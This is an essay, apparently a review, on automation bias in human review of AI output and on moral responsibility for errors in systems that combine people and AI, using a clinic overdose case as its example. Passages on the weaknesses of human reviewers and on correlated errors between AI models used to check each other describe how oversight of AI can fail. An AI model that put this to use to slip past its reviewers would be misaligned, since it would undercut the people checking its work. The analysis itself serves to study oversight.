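*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was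 wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

Pharmacists did much better in an experiment closer to the clinic case. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to compare pictures of filled medicine bottles with a reference picture of the right pill. Each did 100 comparisons with AI advice and 100 without, and about a quarter of the bottles held the wrong pill. Half the pharmacists used an AI system that only marked whether features such as colour and shape matched. The other half also saw how certain the system was.

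Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81 per cent of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI system wrongly approved such a bottle, they still rejected 77 per cent with the simpler version and 83 per cent with the one that displayed its uncertainty. These last two figures are weak evidence because each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, so each percentage rests on 30 decisions and the gap between them is two decisions. False alarms did clearer damage. When the system wrongly objected to a correctly filled bottle, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 81 or 86 per cent, depending on the version.

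The pharmacists could see the answer in the reference picture, while the radiologists had to rely on their own training. That is probably a large part of why wrong advice hurt the radiologists so much more, although the tasks differed in other ways too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more often when its output is harder to verify independently, which fits this explanation. It also reports that explanations of the AI system's reasoning do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

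Wrong advice can pull a reviewer's estimate towards it even where it rarely changes a verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI estimate beside the image. A case counted as automation bias when an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. The rate was about 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent of earlier medical studies.

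They also measured how far the advice moved people. One standard measure divides the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the AI estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model and found that the AI estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. This is reasonable because averaging two independent estimates is usually more accurate than relying on either, and the experts were more accurate with the AI system than without it. But an expert who has moved halfway towards the AI estimate is no longer an independent check on it.

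A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have the necessary knowledge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing faults that gave no outward sign. They ran generic tests instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. AI advice may also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments that found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

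Some people reject correct AI advice more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this among both cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public, who were asked to identify aircraft with AI advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 3.9 per cent in one group and 9.0 per cent in the other. A reviewer who distrusts an AI system will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct work.

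### Attention, time and volume

Over an hour or so, AI advice doesn't seem to stop people from looking. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eyes of the same 30 pharmacists during the bottle experiment. When there was an AI display, between 19 and 26 per cent of their fixations (moments when the eye rests on something) went to it. They still looked at the picture of the filled bottle as many times as before, and they looked at the original pictures for longer when the advice was wrong.

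But the experiment gave the pharmacists unusual reason to stay alert. The AI system's real accuracy was 98.5 per cent, but the researchers chose pictures so that it was right only 79 per cent of the time. A pharmacist who sees a wrong recommendation for about one bottle in five is reminded to check far more often than one who sees it once or twice in a hundred.

Field data over several months are less comforting. Programmers review proposed code changes before these enter a project, and AI agents now write many of the proposals. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written proposals. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by about a fifth between people's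 first and last reviews. The median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a longer queue of proposals and not to closer reading.

Another explanation is that the agents improved, which would make it sensible to approve more of their work with fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. Approval of human-written proposals in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But this doesn't show whether they were growing careless with the agents' work or had good reason to trust it.

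In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images. Under the limit, the experts gave in to wrong advice no more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. They also relied more on the AI estimate overall. Some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure, and others found less. If the pathology result carried over to the clinic, the three-minute quota might let through about as many wrong doses as a looser one, but with larger errors. The size of a dosing error can decide whether the patient is harmed.

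The effort needed to correct an error matters, separately from time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. In a clinic, approving a draft may take one click, while questioning it may mean phoning the ward.

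An employer can't predict from an AI system's accuracy alone how much of its work people will need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39 per cent of one system's cases and 30 per cent of the other's. A hospital that set its pharmacists' quota from a vendor's accuracy figure could easily leave them too little time for review.

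### Perspective

Here a person can still contribute a sense of whether results are physically plausible, which agents tend to lack. In the X-ray sessions, the agents diagnosed many problems by reading code and logs, but the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards one arrangement of the rods when the team was looking for another. The agents then traced this to a bias in how they chose the next spot. The scientist also noticed that the software was reporting directions for rods where the data had no valid signal. Like the plotter on a ship, the scientist could spot absurd figures that looked ordinary to whoever produced them.

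The agents made nearly all of the repairs, and the audit credits the scientist with one fix across three sessions. This differs sharply from what people report about ordinary chatbots and coding assistants. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, who described working out for themselves what a model had misunderstood and steering it back. The two findings are compatible, because the X-ray agents could read each other's files, test the programs and ask one another questions, whereas a chatbot often has only its user to work with. Interviews may also bring out frustrating cases more than a full transcript does.

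Catching an error is useful only to someone who can act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can detect them, and whether the available interventions work. The X-ray scientist could cut the agents off from the instrument at any moment by closing one program. A pharmacist can refuse a draft, but would miss the quota by refusing many.

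### Who will have done the work before?

Naval navigators did the simple jobs themselves before they checked other people's work on them. AI systems tend to take over this kind of early job, such as writing a first draft, doing the first reading of a scan or calculating a dose. People may then be asked to review work they have never done themselves.

The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced professionals depended less on the AI estimate. However, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that suggested diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Hospitals therefore have the strongest reason to give AI to the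 staff who are least able to notice its errors.

Skills can also fade in people who already have them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Because the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, so the study can't show how having AI from the first day affects trainees.

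The X-ray audit suggests that some parts of the career path matter more than others. To see that the measurements were in the wrong places, the scientist needed to know what the experiment was for and what good data look like, but did not need to have written the agents' programs. Explaining the fault did require knowledge of the program, which an agent supplied. A team can work this way as long as it has people who know the experiment's purpose and can recognize good data. The audit covered only one scientist over three sessions, so it gives no evidence about how the next generation will acquire that knowledge.

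*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task to prevent fatigue and over-reliance, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. In the clinic, pharmacists might calculate some doses from scratch each week, which would take more time than the present quota allows.

### AI as the checker

An AI system can also check a person's work, and in some tasks this works well. In Lester's experiment, pharmacists working alone rejected 81 per cent of the wrongly filled bottles. When the AI system correctly flagged a bottle, they rejected 92 per cent with the simple version and 96 per cent with the version that displayed its uncertainty. Counting both right and wrong advice, they made 91 per cent of decisions correctly alone and 93 to 94 per cent with AI. On these figures, an employer who removed the AI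 system because it sometimes misleads people would let more wrong pills through.

An AI check that appears only after a person decides can't influence their initial decision. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, tested a version of this with 50 pharmacists, showing the AI result only if it conflicted with the pharmacist's choice. When the system wrongly challenged a correct decision, pharmacists' trust in it fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when the same kind of wrong advice had been on the screen from the start. Kim and colleagues analysed trust, not accuracy. The two earlier experiments they describe had conflicting results on accuracy. Doctors diagnosed better when the advice came second, but veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their minds after making a decision.

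In Kim's study, 93 per cent of the AI system's wrong identifications confused two pills of the same colour and shape. People presumably confuse those pills too. If so, the person and the AI system will tend to miss the same bottles, and the AI check will add less to the human one than one would expect from its accuracy.

### Are two models two checks?

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another, and buying the second from a different developer is a natural precaution. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested whether this makes the models' judgements independent. They asked models to pick the better answer from each of a set of pairs and compared the choices with reference labels. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their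 errors was 0.56.

In a thousand judgements, a model that is 92 per cent accurate makes 80 errors. If a second model of the same accuracy erred independently, it would repeat about 6 of them and so expose the other 74. With a correlation of 0.56, it repeats about 48 and exposes only 32. Hossain and colleagues express the same loss as a number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

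n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which for these three models is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Taking a majority vote among the three gave 93.3 per cent accuracy. Three independent judges, each right 92 per cent of the time, would have reached about 98 per cent.

Using models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, and three Google models had 0.40 among themselves. Pairing a leading model with a small, weaker one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But weaker models make more errors, and a mixed panel of eleven models scored 91.5 per cent by majority vote, below the three leading models alone.

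Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges all appear to err when a label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked this by corrupting up to 10 per cent of the labels, and the correlation hardly changed. However, they used ten weaker judges that were wrong more than a third of the time. For models that are wrong only 8 per cent of the time, a few bad labels would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors, so the true correlation may be somewhat below 0.56.

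Other measurements also suggest that AI models share errors, though some are stronger evidence than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge, built specifically for making decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence because it defines error as the forecast minus what actually happened. If two forecasters independently and sensibly put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, they will have identical errors whether or not it rains. A high correlation on such questions therefore partly reflects outcomes that surprised all the forecasters in the same way.

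These studies measure how much models' errors overlap when the models have good information. In the clinic, a second model that read the same record would use the same wrong weight. Even a model whose errors were independent of the first one's would approve the dose if it had only that weight to go on. It could question the dose if the hospital also gave it the patient's weight at earlier visits.

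## If thinking is shared across a system, is responsibility shared too?

Distributed cognition treats everyone and everything that worked out the dose in the clinic case as one system. If the whole system produced the overdose, perhaps the whole system is responsible for it. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson has argued for a general version of this conclusion.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, starts from the principle that moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out. He argues that this subject can include more than a human being, because many actions need more than a human being. Most people assume that it is always a human being. A student can't look up a book in an online catalogue without the database, the hardware and the software, so Hanson counts them all, together with the student, as the subject of the action. He calls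 such a combination an "extended agency". One of his examples is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donated organs in several European countries.

Hanson argues that people and a machine can be responsible together, though he doesn't claim that a machine is responsible by itself. In his main example, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson accepts that responsibility requires awareness and free choice, and that only the two people had them. But he argues that nobody could be responsible for running the victim down unless it had happened, and it could not have happened without the car. He concludes that the responsibility belongs to the two people and the car together. He makes the same argument about praise, with an example in which two people use a rope to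 rescue a toddler from a well.

### The missing premise

Hanson's argument also needs the premise that anything necessary for a deed shares responsibility for it. His own examples count against this. The murder needed a victim who ran into the street and the rescue needed a toddler who fell into a well, so the victim would share the guilt and the toddler would share the credit. Hanson lets us disregard things that are trivial, such as the make of the car, or always present, such as gravity, but the victim is neither. In the clinic, the patient was as necessary to the overdose as the AI system was, so the patient would share responsibility too.

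In an earlier paper, *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), Hanson treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Even if he is right, it follows only that everyone who is morally responsible for a harm helped to cause it, not that everything that helped to cause it is morally responsible. The philosopher Ronald Giere makes a similar objection in his reply to Hanson, *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* (2008), arguing that even someone who judges morality by consequences has no reason to hold an object responsible just because it was causally necessary.

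Hanson has a more practical argument about systems that learn. He says that after a person and a program have shaped each other's work for long enough, nobody can tell what each contributed, so we can only assign responsibility to the whole. But this difficulty depends partly on record-keeping. The audit of the X-ray team traced at least nine in ten corrected errors to whoever introduced them, although some of the links were faulty. A failure to trace an error shows only that we don't know who was responsible. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) avoids the difficulty by starting from the judgments and asking who is supposed to understand and stand behind each one. We could then ask the pharmacist to account for the approval without first working out how much of the reasoning was the pharmacist's own.

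Hanson also points out that a woman has more responsibility when she drives a car than when she rides a bicycle, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. Since she is the same woman, he thinks the difference must lie in what she is combined with. He is right, but only because a car or a nuclear arsenal lets her do more harm and so gives her heavier duties. The car and the arsenal don't share those duties.

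Critics object that machines can't be punished. Hanson replies that many punishments break up a harmful combination, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence or a parent takes away a toy that a child is misusing. Heersmink (2016) answers in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* that only the driver and the child mind the loss. Hanson's examples are better evidence about remedies than about responsibility. A hospital could stop using AI drafts under a three-minute quota, which would help prevent another overdose without settling who was to blame for this one.

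### Thinking together without a shared agent

Giere's *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003) describes the Hubble Space Telescope as part of a distributed cognitive system, in which instruments, computers and scientists produce knowledge together. But Giere sees no need for a new kind of agent. The agency in such a system, he writes, "remains simply human agency as ordinarily conceived". On this view, only people acted, even though the record and the AI system helped to work out the dose.

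In *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, Vaesen objects that this position is unstable. If only the scientists can know anything, the telescope only supplies them with data, which is the traditional picture Giere wanted to replace. Giere's reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011), maintains that only the human parts of a system have cognitive states such as knowledge.

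The dispute matters less for blame than for the theory of science. If Vaesen is right that Giere's view reduces to the traditional one, people are still the only agents. If a whole system can know things, it may know them only in the weak sense of containing the information. Vaesen thinks even a strict philosopher could accept that a computer knows things in this sense. A hospital's files might contain the patient's correct weight from an earlier visit, but containing it isn't the awareness that blame requires.

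In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), Giere argues that we can understand these systems without treating them as agents. He doesn't show that a system could never be an agent, and he says this isn't a straightforward factual question. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg asks what might justify treating a system as an agent. He notes that Hutchins attributes perception, memory and even confirmation bias to the navigation team as a whole, which goes well beyond saying that information passes between its members.

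One possible reason to treat a team as an agent is that information flows so densely within it that it forms a unit. Blomberg finds that the ship doesn't fit this description, because the sailors who took bearings passed them to the plotter's table by telephone, which carried little information. He tentatively suggests testing instead whether the system works with representations that none of its members has as their own. Long exchanges between AI programs that no person reads might pass this test, if we don't count the programs as members. But passing would only give us a reason to explain the system's behaviour as an agent's, and wouldn't show that the system understood moral reasons.

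Blomberg leaves the question open and adds that people who use distributed cognition to study a workplace don't need to answer it. For example, an investigator can trace the wrong weight through the clinic without believing that the clinic has a mind.

### Objects that matter but don't answer

Heersmink's own position lies between Hanson's and Giere's. He uses the case of Otto, whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented in 1998 to support their "extended mind" thesis. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of things he would otherwise forget. Clark and Chalmers regard the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it, trusts it and relies on it.

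Heersmink concludes from this that altering the notebook would wrong Otto much as altering his memory would, so the notebook has moral status. It has no intentions, though, so it isn't an agent. Otto and the notebook together are an agent, because Otto uses the notebook to carry out his intentions, but if they do something wrong, Heersmink would hold only Otto responsible.

Heersmink treats an object's integration with its user as a matter of degree that depends on things such as how much information passes between them, how much the user trusts the object and whether it is personalised. A personalised map on a phone can score high, while a traffic sign scores low. The clinic's AI system would also score fairly low, since it sends finished drafts to whichever pharmacist is on duty.

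Heersmink tests his view on Apple Maps, which in 2012 directed drivers in Alaska onto an airport taxiway and sent others in Australia off the highway into a national park. He thinks Apple was right to remove the executive in charge, and that drivers should also have been sceptical of such instructions, but that it makes no sense to blame the map. He is less convincing about a ship that sinks because a sighting instrument malfunctions. He excuses the sailor, the navigator and the captain because he considers the fault beyond human control. But people made and maintained the instrument, and a third bearing might have exposed the fault in time.

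Wachowski (2018), in a commentary on Heersmink's paper, objects that we can't always grade how deeply an instrument is integrated into someone's thinking. Doing so in a large system treats that person as the real thinker and the instrument as an attachment. Wachowski regards people and instruments as equally important parts of one mechanism, and thinks only the system as a whole could have agency.

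Wachowski says his doubts don't affect Heersmink's main claim, but they do show a limit of the rule that the human controller is accountable. In the clinic, one person entered the weight, others designed the software, managers set the quota, and the pharmacist approved the draft, but none of them controlled the rest. Heersmink thinks systems without a central controller usually aren't agents, so his rule leaves open who is accountable in the clinic.

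### Responsibility beyond the individual

The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that anyone is ever morally responsible, but in *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) he asks who would be responsible if anyone were. He suggests looking for the ability to recognise and respond to reasons wherever it occurs, instead of assuming that only individual humans have it. Suppose a group of neuroscientists manipulates a man called Plum into committing murder. Each handles so little of the information that none understands what they are helping to do, yet their combined responses adapt intelligently to reasons. Levy thinks the group might then be a responsible agent, even though none of its members is, and we might hold it to account by dissolving it.

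Levy concedes that few real groups may have these abilities, but insists that individuals don't become blameworthy just because their group isn't the kind of thing we can blame. The pharmacist is blameless if they could not reasonably have known the weight was wrong, even if the hospital is too disorganised to be an agent.

Levy extends this argument to knowledge, because nearly everyone relies on what others tell them. Until the mid-1980s, doctors didn't know that bacteria caused peptic ulcers, so they didn't treat them with antibiotics. Levy thinks those doctors weren't to blame, since a general practitioner sees too few patients to test medical theories. The pharmacist also relied on others, in this case on a record that the hospital presented as reliable, but a pharmacist can check a weight by phoning the ward. Levy blames people for their ignorance only if they recognise a genuine opportunity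 to test their beliefs and pass it up. An investigator applying his view would need to ask whether the pharmacist saw a phone call as a real option under the quota.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Outsiders may be unable to discover who did what, and even when they can, each person's lapse may seem too small to match the harm. A complete log of the clinic's work could remove the first difficulty but not the second, because entering a number in the wrong unit, leaving a weight off a screen and approving a plausible dose are all minor lapses on most days.

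AI gives people another party to blame. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) imagines a therapist who follows recommendations from an AI model of a patient. If the patient comes to harm, people may blame the therapist for following the model, while the vendor says that clinical judgment remained formally human. But responsibility can be spread across many people without AI. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) points out that military targeting already divides human decisions among six stages, from finding a target to assessing the strike. It recommends matching each person's responsibility to their actual ability and authority. On that principle, the managers, who could change the quota, would answer for more than the pharmacist who had to work under it.

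In *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, Parks (2025) argues that victims suffer a further harm when no recognisable person can explain, apologise or put things right. This failure of accountability can occur even if nobody deserves blame. The hospital could prevent it by naming someone to answer the patient's questions.

### Groups as agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the more demanding idea that some organised groups are agents in their own right. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives List's definition of an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both.

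List and Pettit's best-known argument concerns groups that must reach consistent judgments. Suppose three hospital managers agree to adopt an AI system only if it is accurate enough and three minutes is long enough for a check.

| | Accurate enough? | Three minutes enough? | Adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

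If the committee votes on each question separately and follows the results, it will adopt a system that two of its three members think it should reject. In one sense, the decision belongs to the committee but not to most of its members. This doesn't excuse them, because each can still explain their votes and why they accepted the procedure.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites corporate law, which treats a company as a single party and assigns liability to it, as a possible model for groups of AI agents. But a company has money to pay and people a court can question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood, and that responsibility for a company's acts ultimately leads back to identifiable humans.

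*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that companies and AI systems can both have free will in a practical sense if choice and control over their actions best explain what they do. This conflicts with Porter and colleagues' claim that an AI system can't have duties because it can't choose to act otherwise. The paper's argument has little bearing on a program that multiplies a weight by a dose, but it could matter for more autonomous agents. Even then, an agent's ability to choose wouldn't reduce the hospital's duties to the patient.

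Blaming a group also doesn't settle whether its members are to blame. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, explores two ways individuals might remain responsible when a collaboration is responsible as a whole. *Shared Epistemic Responsibility* argues that people can be jointly blameworthy for breaching an obligation they share. If the pharmacist and nurse had a joint duty to compare the recorded weight with the patient, both could be at fault for never doing so, even though neither could easily have done it alone.

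Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, discusses an objection from K. Brad Wray. Wray observes that investigations of malpractice in scientific teams usually end by blaming one researcher, which suggests that credit for a team's discoveries may also belong to individuals. But malpractice is a poor guide to accidents, because it often involves one person knowingly breaking the rules.

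### A hospital and a temporary team

The group-agent view fits a hospital well. A hospital keeps records, sets targets and can change its procedures, and it will still exist when a patient complains two years later. The AI system is part of how the hospital works, rather than a member that shares the blame. The vendor is a separate organisation, responsible for its own decisions.

A hospital can also be expected to combine what its staff know separately. Heersmink describes an example from the philosopher Luciano Floridi in which one person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows that the garage is empty. Together they can work out that Jill has the car, but only if they share what they know. The clinic's pharmacist and nurse were in the same position. The hospital decided what each screen would show, so it can't easily use the excuse that nobody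 had both facts. Its ignorance may result from its own earlier choice, like the ignorance of the man who threw away the treadmill's instruction booklet.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) assumes that giving a system a cognitive task doesn't by itself release a person or institution from their obligations. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026), which uses distributed cognition to study learning, similarly holds that "accountability cannot be delegated". This is a moral judgement, which neither paper derives from facts about cognition. It is a familiar one, because a manager who delegates work to a human assistant still has to answer for choosing the assistant and for the conditions in which they work.

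The group-agent view fits a temporary team much less well. Suppose a doctor, a freelance statistician and two AI agents from different companies spend a week planning vaccine deliveries and then disband. Their plan sends the vaccines to the wrong town. The team had no standing procedures or common funds, and no longer exists to explain itself or change its methods. Levy calls such groups "fleeting" agents, which may have dissolved by the time anyone thinks of holding them to account.

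The problem of many hands describes this case better. An investigator would have to consider the doctor, the statistician, the two companies and whoever assembled the team. *Responsibility for collective epistemic harms* discusses a related situation, in which scientists could prevent a harm only by acting together, but no institution organises them. The most plausible duty here is to get organised, for instance by agreeing at the start who will check the addresses.

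People in a loose team can still share responsibility for a decision they make together. Heersmink gives the example of engineers who discuss whether to release an air-control system with a known bug. If they release it and people are harmed, the whole group can share responsibility, because they knew about the bug and took part in the decision. The doctor and the statistician would share responsibility in this way only if they had known the plan might be wrong.

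### AI as part of the person

An AI assistant that someone uses all day may be more like Otto's notebook than like a colleague. José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold call such systems "AI-extenders" and describe them as tightly coupled with human thinking, meaning closely integrated with it, not lacking in slack. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that removing an extender would also remove the abilities it gives its user.

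In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) ask how extenders affect their users' responsibility. They say that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and act on that deliberation. They then imagine six people, each with a device that changes one of these abilities, three for the better and three for the worse.

Telakivi and colleagues use thought experiments to consider how devices could change a person's responsibility. Riku can't recognise other people's emotions, so he often upsets them without noticing. A helmet that interprets faces and voices lets him notice, and he becomes responsible for behaviour he previously had an excuse for. Reko's assistant plans his days until his choices come from the device rather than from him. Jari's memory aid sometimes supplies events that never happened, and he starts to base moral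 decisions on them. Telakivi and colleagues think Reko and Jari have become less responsible, though they add that our judgement should depend on whether a user chose the device knowing its risks. These cases show what would follow if devices had such effects, but they don't show how often devices have them.

Close integration can therefore raise or lower a person's responsibility, and one device may do both. Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who navigates well with an app but would be nearly lost without it. If the app warns her of a speed limit and she ignores it, she has less excuse than a driver who missed the sign. If it sends her down a road she has no way of knowing is dangerous, she has more excuse, unless she should have kept up her own knowledge of the city.

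*AI as IA* (2025) describes Theodore, who always accepts the advice of a moral AI adviser without hesitation. If the extended-mind thesis is right, the adviser's reasoning might count as Theodore's own, so the less he questions the advice, the stronger the case for treating its errors as his. But someone who never doubts an adviser is also less likely to notice when it is wrong, which may give him an excuse.

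The two conclusions are compatible, because people can hold false beliefs of their own without being to blame for them. Whether Theodore is to blame depends largely on how he came to trust the adviser. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that Clark has proposed "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical practices for deciding what external thinking to rely on. If Theodore could have taken such precautions and didn't, he is at fault for that, even if he couldn't have recognised the bad advice when it came.

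This reasoning applies less well to the clinic's pharmacist, who didn't choose the AI system and can't stop using it without leaving the job. Telakivi and colleagues stress that users need a way to opt out, but an employer can remove it. An employer can also let the software narrow what staff are able to do. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation by limiting people who oversaw an AI system to as few as one option. A person with one option has little of the control that would make the decision their own, however closely they work with the machine.

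## Are there failures for which no one is responsible?

The pharmacist who approved the overdose didn't know the dose was wrong and had little time to find out. If the hospital's managers and the vendor's engineers had equally good excuses, nobody would be to blame for the overdose. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether AI creates such responsibility gaps.

### Matthias's argument

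Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His five-step argument concerns machines that keep learning while people use them.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives this control to the operator, who can predict what the machine will do and so answers for the results. If the machine doesn't work as the manual describes, the manufacturer answers.
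3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over that behaviour to be responsible for it.
5. Nobody else has that control either, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up machines that learn, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but the system learns by trial and error, so mistakes are unavoidable.

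A harm for which nobody is responsible isn't always a responsibility gap. Matthias also imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, through a sandstorm and with a 20-minute radio delay, and loses it in a hole. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains that a gap also requires a need for someone to be responsible. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we don't feel that anything is missing.

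The weakest step in the argument is from being unable to predict an error to having no control over it. The lift's manufacturer can predict that some people will be left waiting, though not which executive. Matthias considers this in a note and replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But a builder who knows that three in every hundred of their balconies will collapse can't excuse a death by saying that nobody knew which one. Being able to foresee the kind of harm is usually enough for blame. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate matter.

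The argument also doesn't fit the clinic. The AI system there multiplied a weight by a dose, and it would have drafted 154 milligrams every time anyone gave it that weight. If there is a gap in responsibility for the overdose, it comes from the excuses of the people around the system, not from anything the system learned.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. It imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The programmers couldn't control or predict what the weapon would do after it had learned from experience. The commanding officer's orders no longer determined which targets it chose. According to *Responsibility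 Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025), Sparrow would hold the machine responsible only if it had inner states as complex as a person's and could convince us that they were real.

Sparrow adds a premise that Matthias doesn't use, which is that a war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using these weapons at all would be unethical. His conclusion doesn't carry over directly to medicine, where no such rule applies. Patients sometimes die in well-run hospitals through nobody's fault, and few people would close the hospitals for that reason.

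### Four gaps, and the wish to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps.

*The culpability gap* is Matthias's gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In one example, the driver, the carmaker, several software companies and the traffic authorities all contributed to an avoidable crash involving a partly automated car, but none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone.

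*The moral accountability gap* arises when people can't explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. (Porter and colleagues give "moral accountability" a different meaning.)

*The public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies. Some American states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain its mistakes.

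*The active responsibility gap* concerns duties people have before anything goes wrong. For example, a manager in a technology company may sincerely believe that it isn't her job to limit the harm her product does to people's privacy or well-being.

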